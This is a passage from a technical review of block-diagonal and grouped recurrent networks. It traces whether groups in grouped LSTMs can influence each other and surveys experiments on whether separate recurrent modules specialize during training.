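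Groups that are connected may still exchange little information, because a network can learn to ignore the inputs each group receives from the others. For example, training could give Dreamer's recurrent state almost no weight in the summary, which would leave the blocks nearly separate. Hafner and colleagues did not measure whether this happens. Gao and colleagues, like Tan and Wang, report only how well whole networks perform, so their results don't show what the individual groups learned.

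Of Gao and colleagues' networks, the ones without rearrangement are the most promising for studying groups one at a time. The two-group version has a perplexity about 5% higher than the dense LSTM's, but its two halves don't affect each other before the output layer. The halves might still have learned much the same things.

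## Whether the groups are in fact separate once the whole network is counted

A block-diagonal recurrent matrix keeps groups separate only if no other part of the network connects them. In Gao and colleagues' two-group language model without rearrangement, nothing connects the groups before the output layer, as the parameter count shows. The input and output word tables each hold 1,500 weights for each of 10,000 words, or 30 million weights in total. The two grouped LSTM layers have 18 million more. These add up to the published total of 48 million, so the model has no additional large matrix, such as a projection, that could mix the groups.

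Most grouped networks have more connections than this one. To find out which groups can affect each other, we have to follow every route a signal can take.

### Following a signal with tables

Each connection in a network with $K$ groups per layer has a $K$ by $K$ table of zeros and ones. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if the connection lets group $j$ affect group $i$. With two groups, grouped weights have the table $I$ and dense weights have the table $J$:

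$$
I = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad
J = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.
$$

When a signal passes through several connections, we multiply their tables, with the last connection on the left. Each entry of the product counts the routes from one group to another, so a zero means that no route exists. For example, every entry of $J \times J$ is 2, because a signal that crosses two dense connections can pass through either group on the way. We can treat each group as a whole because the units inside each block are fully connected.

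Take a network with two LSTM layers and two groups in each. A signal might stay in the first layer for $b$ time steps, move up, and stay in the second layer for $a$ steps. Writing $\bar R_1$, $\bar W_2$ and $\bar R_2$ for the tables of the first recurrent matrices, the input matrices between the layers and the second recurrent matrices, the table for the whole path is

$$\bar R_2^{\,a}\,\bar W_2\,\bar R_1^{\,b}.$$

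The cell memory adds no routes between groups.

If all the weights are in groups, every factor is $I$, so the product is also $I$. The first group of the second layer never receives anything from the second group of the first layer, however long the text is.

Now suppose the input matrices between the layers are dense, as in Van Keirsbilck and colleagues' networks. Then $\bar W_2$ is $J$ and the product is $J$, so every group in the upper layer reads both groups below. But a signal that stays within a layer never passes through $\bar W_2$. Its table is still $I \times I \times \dots = I$, so the two groups of a layer don't affect each other's later states. One larger table shows this for all four groups at once, with the first layer's groups listed before the second's:

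$$
\begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ J & I\end{pmatrix}^{n}
= \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ nJ & I\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The zeros remain after any number of moves $n$, because the dense connection only carries signals upward and no connection carries them back down to a different group. A researcher could therefore compute the states of a first-layer group from the text alone, but would need the outputs of the entire first layer to compute those of a second-layer group.

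With rearrangement between time steps, the recurrent table becomes $J$, and each group depends on both groups after one step. Individual units take longer to mix. In the earlier example with eight units, each unit depends on only four units at the previous step, but on all eight two steps back.

A 0 in these tables means one group can't affect another, but a 1 means only that it could. Layer normalization, for instance, has the table $J$, even though it passes nothing between groups except their shared mean and variance. Dense recurrent weights can also have little effect, as in the GRU that Zucchet and Orvieto found to be almost diagonal at the start of training.

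### How quickly reordering mixes the groups

A single reordering connects every pair of groups only if the group size $G$ is at least the number of groups $K$. The reordered list takes one unit from each group in turn, then starts again with the first group. The next computation cuts this list into runs of $G$ units, so if $G$ is at least $K$, every run contains a unit from every old group.

If the groups are smaller than that, each new group reads only $G$ old ones. Those had themselves read $G$ groups each, so after $s$ reorderings the number reached is $G^s$, up to the maximum of $K$. The groups are fully mixed once

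$$G^s \ge K.$$

For 16 units in eight groups of two, the new order is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first new group receives units 1 and 3, which came from the first two groups. After a second reordering, the first group depends on four of the original groups, and after a third, on all eight.

| Units in layer | Groups | Units per group | Reorderings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2 | 750 | 1 |
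| 256 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 2 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | Never mixes |

The first two rows match layers in Gao and colleagues' language and translation models. In the most finely divided layers of those models, each group has just enough units to spread a signal to every group in one step. With 512 groups of two units each, a network that reordered its units at each time step would need nine words to do the same. When each group is a single unit, the reordering procedure leaves the order unchanged, so the groups in a diagonal network stay separate.

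Dao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Monarch*, worked out what two block-diagonal matrices can compute with this kind of reordering between them. They wanted cheaper replacements for the dense matrices in large networks. For a vector of $n = m^2$ numbers, a Monarch matrix has the form

$$M = P\,L\,P^{\mathsf T} R.$$

$L$ and $R$ each have $m$ blocks of size $m$ by $m$. When the number of groups equals the number of units in each group, $P$ is the same as Gao and colleagues' reordering. Without the input and the $\tanh$, two time steps of their reordered layer also form a Monarch matrix, except for the order of the numbers going in and out.

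Every output of $M$ can depend on every input, although $M$ has only $2n\sqrt{n}$ weights. When $n = 1{,}024$, that is 65,536 weights, a sixteenth of what a dense matrix needs. $M$ needs fewer weights because it limits how much the groups exchange. $R$ computes $m$ numbers in each group, and the reordering sends one of them to each new group, so an old group can affect a new one only through that single number.

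$M$ consists of $m^2$ slices of size $m$ by $m$, each of rank 1. With 1,024 inputs, each slice has 1,024 entries, but 64 numbers determine them. Larger groups exchange more. In Gao and colleagues' language model, each of the two groups sends 375 of its 750 units to the other.

Even such narrow exchange allows a lot of computation. Monarch matrices include all butterfly matrices, which follow the pattern of the fast Fourier transform, a fast way to split a signal into frequencies. A butterfly matrix combines numbers in pairs, stage by stage, until every output depends on every input. For 1,024 numbers this takes ten stages. The product of the first five stages gives one factor of a Monarch matrix, and the product of the last five gives the other. Dao and colleagues note that a product of two Monarch matrices (one of them transposed) can carry out a convolution, and a product of two such pairs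 can carry out a Fourier transform. A network could therefore store only block-diagonal matrices and still compute a function in which no group is separate.

Their experiments suggest that this form of exchange is good enough for many purposes. They replaced the dense matrices in GPT-2-Small, a Transformer, and trained it on a set of Wikipedia articles. This version had 72 million parameters instead of 124 million, and its perplexity was 20.7, compared with 20.6 for the dense version. But they typically used only two to four blocks, which lets each pair of groups exchange far more than one number. They also didn't test how much worse the network would be without the reordering, and none of these layers was recurrent.

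### Reading the same word

In Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's design, each first-layer group receives its own slice of the word vector, so the table of word vectors works like several smaller tables placed side by side. Only group 1 uses the first slice, so the errors that reach that slice through the LSTM all come from group 1.

However, every slice represents the same word, so two groups with no route between them still process the same text and can have closely related states. If both respond to question marks, for example, their states will change together at each one.

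A correlation between two groups is no evidence that they are connected. A better test is to change one group's state directly, run the network on the rest of the same text, and see whether the other group's later states change. If every weight stays within a single group, they won't change at all.

### Sharing one prediction

The output layer adds the groups' scores and turns the total into probabilities. If $s^k_w$ is the score that group $k$ gives to word $w$, the probability of the word is

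$$
p(w) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_k s^k_w\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left(\sum_k s^k_v\right)}
\;\propto\; \prod_k \exp(s^k_w).
$$

This makes the groups a product of experts, a model that multiplies several probability distributions and rescales the result to sum to 1. One group can almost rule out a word by giving it a very low score, even if the other groups score it highly.

The product also ties the groups together in training. If the correct word is $w^*$, the loss is $-\ln p(w^*)$, and its derivative with respect to one group's score for a word $v$ is

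$$
\frac{\partial\left(-\ln p(w^*)\right)}{\partial s^k_v} =
\begin{cases}
p(v) - 1 & \text{if } v = w^*\\
p(v) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $k$, so every group gets the same error signal for its scores. This signal depends on the groups' combined prediction.

Suppose the next word must be "was" or "were", and "were" is correct. Group A scores "were" 2 points higher than "was", while group B scores them equally. The network gives "were" a probability of 0.88, so both groups get an error of 0.12. Trained alone, group B would have given "were" a probability of 0.5, with an error of 0.5. If group B now learns to score "were" 2 points higher too, the probability rises to 0.98 and the error for both groups falls to 0.02.

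Because the groups share an error, once one group has learned a distinction, the others reduce that error less by learning it too. This mildly discourages duplication, even when no weights connect the groups. Several groups could still learn the same distinction at the same time, before any of them predicts it well. The shared error also makes it harder to treat a separate group as an independent learner, because what it learns depends on what the others have already learned.

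The training software can also link the groups. In okuchaiev's training instructions, a setting limits the size of the gradient (the set of adjustments that training calculates) for the LSTM layers. If the software applies this limit to all the layers' weights together, as such settings usually do, a large error in one group shrinks the updates to every group.

These links through the loss and the gradient limit affect how the weights develop. After training, when the network reads a fixed text, the output layer does not influence any group's state.

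### Writing text connects the groups

When a network generates text, it picks a word from its prediction and reads that word as its next input. All the groups influence the choice, and the chosen word then influences all the groups. For two groups, the tables for these two connections multiply to give

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = J.
$$

Groups that are completely separate when the network processes existing text become connected when it generates text, because each generated word is fed back as input. This feedback also lets the upper layer affect the lower one, which it otherwise cannot do. The same is true of networks that translate or generate headlines, since their earlier output words are also fed back as input.

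The loop carries little information per step. In a model with a perplexity of 36, each word carries about 5.2 bits on average (log₂ 36), while a projected hidden state of 1,024 numbers could carry far more. But the effect of a single word can grow quickly. If removing one group changes "were" to "was", all the remaining groups process a different sentence from that point on.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the network on fixed text. If removing a group then changes another group's states, some other connection must be responsible.

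### An undivided projection in the group LSTM

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg write that each group's hidden state depends only on that group's own input, previous hidden state and memory. Their parameter counts point to a different network. The gates of a layer with $k$ groups need $8np/k$ weights and $4n$ biases. If the projection is undivided, it needs another $np$ weights, so the two layers have

$$2\left(\frac{8np}{k} + np + 4n\right)$$

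parameters. If each group had its own projection, from its $n/k$ cells to its $p/k$ outputs, the middle term would be $np/k$. For $n$ = 8,192, $p$ = 1,024 and four groups, the two possibilities are

$$
\begin{aligned}
2\,(16{,}777{,}216 + 8{,}388{,}608 + 32{,}768) &= 50{,}397{,}184\\
2\,(16{,}777{,}216 + 2{,}097{,}152 + 32{,}768) &= 37{,}814{,}272.
\end{aligned}
$$

The published count is 50,397,184. The other sizes in the final version of the paper match the undivided formula just as exactly:

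| Groups | Published parameters | Undivided projection | Divided projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83,951,616 | 83,951,616 | 75,563,008 |
| 4 | 50,397,184 | 50,397,184 | 37,814,272 |
| 8 | 33,619,968 | 33,619,968 | 18,939,904 |

The first version of the paper counts half as many gate weights, $4np/k$ per layer, but includes the full $np$ for the projection. For 16 groups, the total is 21,037,056 parameters. Dividing the projection into 16 groups as well would have reduced the total to 5,308,416.

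An undivided projection mixes the groups at every time step. The gates have the table $I$ and the projection has the table $J$, so the path from the cells through the projection to the next step's gates has the table $I \times J = J$. In the four-group network, each group's gates would receive a different 256-number summary of the whole layer, much as DreamerV3's blocks receive a shared summary.

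Kuchaiev and Ginsburg might have calculated the counts from a formula that overlooked a divided projection. The documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.contrib.rnn.GLSTMCell*, which is based on their paper, doesn't settle whether the projection is divided. It describes one smaller LSTM per group, each producing its own part of the output, which suggests a divided projection. But it lists a single setting for the projection's size and doesn't specify whether the groups share the projection's weights. The cell rejects a projection size that isn't divisible by the number of groups, but it would have to do so whether or not the projection is divided, because the next time step cuts the projected state into equal slices.

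Counting the weights of a small cell would show whether the software divides the projection among the groups. The example in TensorFlow's documentation has 128 units in four groups. With a projection to 64 numbers, it would have 128 × 64 = 8,192 projection weights if the projection were undivided, and 4 × 32 × 16 = 2,048 if it were divided.

The projection was more likely undivided, since the counts in both versions of the paper fit an undivided projection exactly. If so, it mixed the groups after every word, and isolation between groups can't explain why the four-group network did worse than the F-LSTM on the benchmark. A more plausible cause is that each group's gates received only a quarter of the word vector and a quarter of the projected state.

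Gao and colleagues object that the design cuts the connections between groups. That objection would then apply to the group LSTM as its inventors described it, but not to the one they probably trained. The inventors' benchmark results would also be weak evidence about whether text has independent feature groups, since the network never had to keep the groups' features separate.

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg describe the design as "well suited for model parallelism", meaning that each group could run on a different processor. With an undivided projection, the processors would have to combine their results at every word. Dividing the projection would remove that step and, with eight groups, cut another 44% of the LSTM parameters.

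### Where published designs mix their groups

Applying the same analysis to the main designs gives the following picture for a network that reads fixed text:

| Network | Groups within a layer | Groups in successive layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, no rearrangement | Separate | Separate |
| Van Keirsbilck and colleagues | Separate | Mixed by dense input weights |
| sLSTM blocks with heads | Separate | Mixed by a dense MLP |
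| ESPnet's grouped LSTM | Separate | Mixed by the order of the outputs |
| Gao and colleagues, with rearrangement | Mixed | Mixed by reordering |
| Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, as counted | Mixed | Mixed by the projection |

In the first four networks, a researcher can study one group in a layer without tracking the layer's other groups. The first network is the only one where the researcher can also trace a group to the output without tracking the others.

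### When blocks are only a choice of coordinates

Even when no route connects two groups, the separation may depend on how we choose to write down the network. This is the case for a linear recurrent layer that applies the same matrices at every step:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

Suppose two units each keep 0.6 of their own value and add 0.3 of the other's:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

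If we describe the network by the sum and difference of its two units' values, it consists of two separate units, even though the original units look thoroughly connected. At each step, leaving the input aside, the sum shrinks to 0.9 of its old value and the difference shrinks to 0.3, so one unit has a long memory and the other a short one.

The general version replaces $h_t$ with new coordinates $z_t$, where $h_t = S z_t$ for some invertible matrix $S$. The layer becomes

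$$z_t = (S^{-1}AS)\,z_{t-1} + (S^{-1}B)\,x_t, \qquad y_t = (CS)\,z_t.$$

It gives exactly the same outputs as before. For almost any $A$, some choice of $S$ makes $S^{-1}AS$ diagonal. This can require complex numbers, which the 2 by 2 blocks described earlier avoid. Zucchet and Orvieto note that a randomly initialized $A$ has this property with probability one. An exception is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&1\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

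but changing either 0.9 to 0.91 removes the problem.

The new input and output matrices, $S^{-1}B$ and $CS$, are generally dense. If the network already allows dense matrices there, requiring $A$ to have small blocks hardly restricts what it can compute, so the zeros between the blocks are not evidence of separate functions. The equivalence no longer holds if each group may read only its own slice of the input, because changing coordinates would usually mix the slices.

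The choice of coordinates still matters for training, because Adam's step sizes depend on which numbers the network stores as weights.

The equivalence also requires the recurrent matrix to stay the same over time. In the shuffling task, each input needs a different matrix, and no single set of coordinates can make all of these matrices diagonal. This is because diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, while the order of the shuffles matters.

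A partial split is possible, though. If we store one number for each object, a shuffle changes their positions but not their total. The total can therefore have its own block. The remaining coordinates, one fewer than the number of objects, can't be split further. This may explain why Dubinin and colleagues found that blocks of two were enough for three objects and blocks of three for four. By the same argument, blocks of four should be enough for five objects, but theirs scored 88%, so training may have failed to find the exact solution.

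An LSTM doesn't allow such changes of coordinates, because its gates act on each unit separately. Suppose one unit has a forget gate of 0.9 and another has a forget gate of 0.1. Ignoring new input, the old memories simply shrink by those factors:

$$c_1 \rightarrow 0.9\,c_1, \qquad c_2 \rightarrow 0.1\,c_2.$$

Now describe them by half their sum, $z_1$, and half their difference, $z_2$. The same step becomes

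$$z_1 \rightarrow 0.5\,z_1 + 0.4\,z_2, \qquad z_2 \rightarrow 0.4\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2.$$

The two separate memories are now connected, and no pair of forget gates acting separately on $z_1$ and $z_2$ could produce this step. The gates also change with every word, unlike the fixed matrix $A$, so the mixing would change too.

The changes that preserve the form of an LSTM are very limited: we can reorder its units, or reverse the sign of a unit's memory and output and adjust the weights to match. Neither change can remove a connection between two units. Block-diagonal weights are therefore a real restriction in an LSTM, and a dense LSTM has hidden groups only if some reordering of its units makes all four recurrent matrices block-diagonal. This is easy to check by tracing which units have nonzero weights between them. In an ordinary dense LSTM, training leaves almost no weight at exactly zero, so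 all the units would form a single group.

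## Whether separate recurrent modules specialize when trained: controlled experiments

Block-diagonal weights separate the groups within some LSTM layers, but the groups may or may not learn different functions during training. This is hard to test on text because nobody knows in advance how the task of predicting it should divide into parts. Some researchers have instead trained small networks on artificial tasks whose parts are known.

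In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two recurrent modules and varied the number of connections between them. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), they repeated the experiment with smaller modules and also varied the inputs, outputs and sub-tasks. These experiments come close to directly testing whether separate groups specialize, but none of the networks was an LSTM.

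### Two digits and one shared bit

In the basic version, each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network has to answer with one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and with the other digit otherwise. For example, if the rule is to give the first digit when the parities match, the answer for a 4 and a 7 is 7.

The modules could divide this task so that each recognizes only its own digit and sends the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. But training rewards only correct answers, so a module may instead learn to recognize both digits if it receives enough information about the other image.

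The modules are simple recurrent layers. The state of module 1 is

$$h^1_t = \tanh(W^1 x^1 + R^1 h^1_{t-1} + S^1 h^2_{t-1} + b^1),$$

where $S^1$ holds the weights from module 2 to module 1. Module 2 has an equation of the same form. If both $S$ matrices are zero, the modules make up one recurrent layer with a block-diagonal matrix, and if both are dense, they make up one dense layer. Béna and Goodman let a fraction $p$ of the entries be nonzero, down to a single connection in each direction.

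They convert $p$ into $Q$, a standard score for how modular a network's wiring is. $Q$ is the share of connections that lie within modules, minus the share expected from random wiring. Two modules of $n$ neurons have $2n^2$ connections within them and $2pn^2$ between them, and random wiring would put half of the total within modules:

$$Q = \frac{2n^2}{2n^2 + 2pn^2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}.$$

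For modules of 25 neurons, this gives:

| Fraction $p$ | Connections in each direction | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.11 | about 69 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With $K$ equal groups, the highest possible score is $1 - 1/K$, so a recurrent layer with four unconnected groups scores 0.75. Gao and colleagues' two-group layer with rearrangement between time steps scores 0, the same as a dense layer, because each unit gets half of its recurrent connections from the other group.

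### Three measures of specialization

Béna and Goodman used three measures of what a module does, since wiring scores don't show this. One was probing, in which they froze the trained network and trained a new classifier to identify one of the digits from a single module. If the module is specialized, the classifier should identify that module's own digit well and the other poorly.

For ablation, they trained one readout to identify the digits from both modules, then blanked out one module and measured how much worse the readout became at identifying each digit. For correlation, they compared a module's hidden states across pairs of inputs that share one digit. If the states stay similar when only the second digit changes, the module responds mainly to the first.

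They then combined the results into one score. Let $M(m,k)$ be a measure of how strongly module $m$ relates to digit $k$, and let $b$ be its baseline, such as chance accuracy. The score $F$ is

$$\bar M(m,k) = \frac{M(m,k)-b}{1-b}, \qquad F^m = \bar M(m,1) - \bar M(m,2), \qquad F = \frac{|F^1 - F^2|}{2}.$$

Suppose a probe of module 1 identifies digit 1 95% of the time and digit 2 40% of the time. With ten possible digits, $b$ is 0.1, so the rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.33, and $F^1$ is 0.61. If module 2 shows the reverse pattern, $F$ is also 0.61. If probes identify both digits equally well from each module, or if both modules specialize equally in the same digit, $F$ is 0.

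In the 2021 experiments, Béna and Goodman found that a retrained readout could identify the digits very well even when a module's recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the module's state preserved so much of the image. They therefore put a five-neuron bottleneck after each module and retrained only the weights after the bottleneck. Similarly, a successful probe of an LSTM group would show that the group's state contains some information, but not that the group learned to extract or use it.

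### Specialization only near complete separation

With modules of 25 neurons, all three measures showed weak specialization even when $Q$ was above 0.4. The measures rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum of 0.5.

The result was even more extreme in the 2021 networks, which had 100 neurons per module. Over ten repeats, the bottleneck and correlation measures began to rise only when $Q$ passed 0.49, at which point fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained between the modules. The study's third measure was how many of the 5% of weights most useful for recognizing each digit lay in each module. It began to rise earlier, but rose only slightly until $Q$ reached about 0.4.

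One bit is enough to solve the task, but 100 connections can carry far more, since each passes on a number at every time step. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy also increased with $p$, so training encouraged the modules to use the extra connections rather than send only the one necessary bit.

### Inputs, module size and outputs

The modules specialized much more when each received a separate image than when both received both images. They specialized less when the two digits were more often the same, because recognizing one digit then revealed much about the other. They specialized more when they read letters from two different sets, so that skill at one sub-task helped less with the other.

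The number of connections between modules mattered most for specialization when the modules received separate images, whereas the number of neurons per module mattered most when they shared the same images. With shared images, the modules specialized when each was just too small to recognize both digits alone. Limiting module size can therefore produce some specialization even when every module receives all the inputs.

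A shared readout also helped the modules specialize. When each module had its own readout and the more confident one decided the answer, one module often took over the decisions and had to learn both digits. Béna and Goodman note that dividing the modules into one that decides and one that advises is arguably a kind of specialization, though their measures don't count it.

Specialization can also change within a single sequence. A module became more specialized when its digit appeared and less specialized as information arrived from the other module.

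*One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026) found that two hidden states can take on different roles even when they share weights, if their inputs differ. One Transformer updated the two states in turn while solving Sudoku and maze puzzles. When only one state received the puzzle directly, that state left some squares undecided, while the other always contained a complete proposed solution. When both received the puzzle, this difference nearly vanished, and Sudoku accuracy fell from about 59% to 51%. Adding a learned label for each state brought accuracy back to 58%, so the Transformer needed some way to tell the states apart, but not necessarily different inputs.

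Those two states exchange information at every update, which would have worked against specialization in the digit experiments. But Shen and colleagues examined how settled each state was, not which part of the puzzle it handled. Free exchange may let modules take on different roles in a procedure while still preventing them from holding different information.

### What this predicts for grouped LSTMs

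How the digit experiments apply to grouped LSTMs can only be inferred, because the networks and tasks are so different. Judging by wiring alone, specialization seems likely in layers with no connections between groups, the arrangement most favorable to it. It seems unlikely in layers that mix their groups at every step, through rearrangement or an undivided projection.

The inputs to these grouped LSTMs are less favorable to specialization. Each group in a G-LSTM receives a different slice of the same word's vector, which is more like two modules receiving the same digit than two modules receiving different digits. In Van Keirsbilck and colleagues' model, every group receives the whole input, exactly as in the shared-input condition.

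An sLSTM head falls in between. Its slice of the input comes from a dense layer that could send the heads different information or all the same information. The word vectors of a G-LSTM are also trainable, so in both designs training partly determines how much the groups' inputs differ, whereas the digit images were fixed.

When groups share most of their inputs, their size should matter most to whether they specialize. Heads of 64 units seem more likely to specialize than groups of 2,048 cells. However, whether a module counts as small depends on its task, and predicting text is so much harder than recognizing two digits that even a group of 2,048 cells may be small enough to specialize.

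The shared output layer of an LSTM language model is another point in favor of specialization. But the digit task had two equal parts, one per module, and text has no such obvious division into four or eight parts. If the natural parts of the task don't match the number and size of the groups, one function could spread over several groups, or one group could perform several functions.

### Simple units and LSTM cells

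The type of unit may also matter. The digit modules used plain $\tanh$ units and received their images for only two to five time steps. An LSTM's groups could specialize by how long they retain information, which the digit task hardly tests.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compared recurrent networks with $\tanh$ units and with softplus units, whose output is never negative. Each network learned 11 tasks. The comparison covered two of them that have nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Saha and colleagues scored how selectively they could damage each task by removing part of the network, with 0 meaning not at all:

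| | Softplus | $\tanh$ |
|---|---|---|
| Units specialized for one task | 74% | 30% |
| Score when removing individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Score after rotating the coordinates | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Score after a more general linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the $\tanh$ network, the two tasks were partly separable, but along directions that each combined many units. Béna and Goodman's measures apply only to the two modules fixed in advance, so they would not detect a division of labor that cut across both. An LSTM could also have such a division, but it wouldn't help a researcher who wanted to understand the network one group at a time.

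It's hard to guess which kind of network an LSTM would resemble. Its hidden values can be negative, like those of $\tanh$ units, but its gates are nonnegative and act on each unit separately.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* that the starting weights affect specialization more than the activation function does. Earlier work had found that networks with sigmoidal units specialize and those with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) do not. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues reversed both results by choosing the starting weights.

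Their explanation is a race between parts of the network to reduce the same error. They analyzed a linear network with two hidden neurons, each forming a path from the input to the output. If one path finishes learning before the other gets going, little error remains and the slower neuron stays inactive. The speed of a path depends on

$$k = \sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2},$$

where $s$ is the strength of the relationship to be learned and $\lambda$ is the difference between the path's squared output weight and its squared input weights. With $s$ = 1, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 3 raises $k$ from 2 to 3.6.

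If the same thing happens in a grouped LSTM, groups of equal size with similar starting weights should learn at similar speeds and may duplicate each other. Very unequal starting weights would reduce this duplication, but they might do so by leaving some groups idle, because when one group learns a feature first, the others won't necessarily learn different ones.

### What a module has to be kept from

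*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) derives a stricter condition from a mathematical analysis of linear networks. In its datasets, each example has a few binary features, such as an object's size, shape and color, and an input that identifies that example. Some outputs depend only on the features, while others are different for every example. The network can get the first kind right either by using the features or by memorizing examples.

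Using the features alone generalizes much better than memorizing their combinations. Three binary features have eight combinations, and a network that memorizes must be trained on all eight. A module that uses only the features needs three suitable examples, which a random set of four contains 91% of the time.

Even so, no dense network in their analysis learned to rely on the features alone. Giving the two kinds of output separate hidden layers helped but did not produce full specialization. A module specialized fully only if it received only the features and produced only the feature outputs. If it received other information that correlated with its outputs, it learned to use that too.

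They also trained nonlinear networks on images of three digits in a row, with one set of outputs for the separate digits and another for the whole number from 0 to 999. Splitting the network between the two sets of outputs greatly improved its answers for the separate digits on new images. Both halves saw the whole image, so the improvement didn't require separate inputs here. However, this problem was easier than the one in the theory, because the images contained no extra input identifying the whole number.

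A grouped LSTM language model meets neither condition, because its groups all read the same word and all contribute to the same predictions. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect perfect specialization. A group could still do most of one job and a little of several others, which might be enough to make it worth studying.

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful result for single neurons, assuming that activity can't be negative and that the network uses as little of it as possible. A neuron that encodes a variable then needs a constant offset to keep its activity at or above zero. Suppose two variables each go down to −1. Two separate neurons need offsets of 1 each, which adds $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ to the squared activity. One neuron encoding their sum needs an offset of 2 if both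 variables can be at their lowest together, which adds 4. If the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs an offset of only 1, which adds 1.

Whether two variables end up in separate neurons therefore depends on whether their extreme values can occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this in recurrent networks that tracked an animal's position and its displacement from a reward. The two variables stayed in separate neurons when some rooms had randomly placed rewards, but mixed when every room had fixed reward locations.

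In text, singular and plural subjects occur both inside and outside relative clauses, so by this rule a network should store number and clause in separate neurons. But LSTM units can take negative values, and in one of Dorrell and colleagues' tasks the separation disappeared without the constraints they had placed on the network. The theory also doesn't predict which neurons would end up in the same group.

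### When specialization would pay but training misses it

One might expect training to find a division of labor whenever it improves predictions. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this with data that followed a known set of rules. In the recurrent version, a label $c_n$ picks one of $R$ rules at random at each step, and the rule determines how a hidden state changes:

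$$s_n = A_{c_n}s_{n-1} + B_{c_n}x_n, \qquad y_n = w^{\mathsf T}s_n.$$

The network sees the inputs $x_n$ and the labels and has to predict $y_n$, or its sign. The ideal modular network has one module per rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs of about the same size:

| Design | How it combines its modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Has only one large module |
| Modular | Learns each module's share of the output from the inputs and the label |
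| Modular-op | Learns each module's share from the label alone |
| GT-Modular | Always uses the correct module for the rule |

They measured two ways in which a network can fall short of the ideal. Collapse means that some modules go unused. If $p(m)$ is the average share of module $m$, collapse in the worst case is $1 - R\min_m p(m)$. Poor specialization means that a module's share says little about which rule is in force. One measure of this is

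$$1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R},$$

where $I(m;r)$ is the mutual information between modules and rules, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 0 if every rule has its own module and 1 if the modules' shares are the same for every rule.

A network can be specialized and still waste a module. For example, with four equally common rules, two modules might handle one rule each, a third the other two, and the fourth none. The collapse score is then 1, the worst possible, but the mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so the specialization measure is 0.25, which is fairly good.

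Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks with recurrent, feedforward or attention modules on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The networks with the correct assignment built in usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular networks beat the monolithic ones only slightly. Their modules were more specialized than under random assignment but far from ideal. Both collapse and poor specialization got worse as the number of rules grew. The recurrent networks' performance followed the same general pattern.

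Even the networks that chose modules from the rule label alone did not reliably find the right assignment. Training can thus miss a division of labor that is available, useful and clearly signaled. A grouped LSTM has a harder problem, since text has no labels for its rules. The LSTM also has no mechanism for switching groups on and off, so collapse would take a different form, such as a group whose output weights are close to zero.

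### Training for specialization directly

If the ordinary training objective doesn't reliably produce specialization, researchers can add it to the objective. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, divided the units of a recurrent network into two halves and penalized the mutual information between them. They minimized

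$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_I \hat I,$$

where $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalizes large weights and $\hat I$ is the estimated mutual information. A second neural network supplies the estimate and trains alongside the first.

In one task, the network had to remember two independent bits, which brief pulses could switch on or off. The network had 40 units, and neither half was assigned a particular bit. It learned the task in all 20 runs with the penalty and all 20 without it. Tomoda and colleagues scored how differently the two halves correlated with the two outputs, from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete separation. The score averaged 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it.

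They also trained a GRU, which is closer to an LSTM, to separate a sum of two chaotic signals. It recovered the signals accurately, and its separation score averaged 0.49. The scores varied widely between runs in both tasks because the halves did not always divide the work cleanly.

The weights were much less modular than the activity. In the GRU, $Q$ was 0.38 when calculated from the correlations between units and only 0.09 when calculated from the recurrent weights. Removing the penalty on large weights lowered the weight-based $Q$ to 0.01 but left the correlation-based $Q$ unchanged. In both tasks, the activity separated earlier in training than the weights did. Functions can therefore separate without separate wiring. Béna and Goodman had found that even substantial separation in the wiring does not guarantee separate functions.

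In half of the memory runs, no clear modules formed in the weights despite the penalty. In the example that Tomoda and colleagues analyzed, one half of the network handled both bits while the other produced mostly noise. Two halves share little information if one contains hardly any, so a low penalty doesn't prove that they have divided the task.

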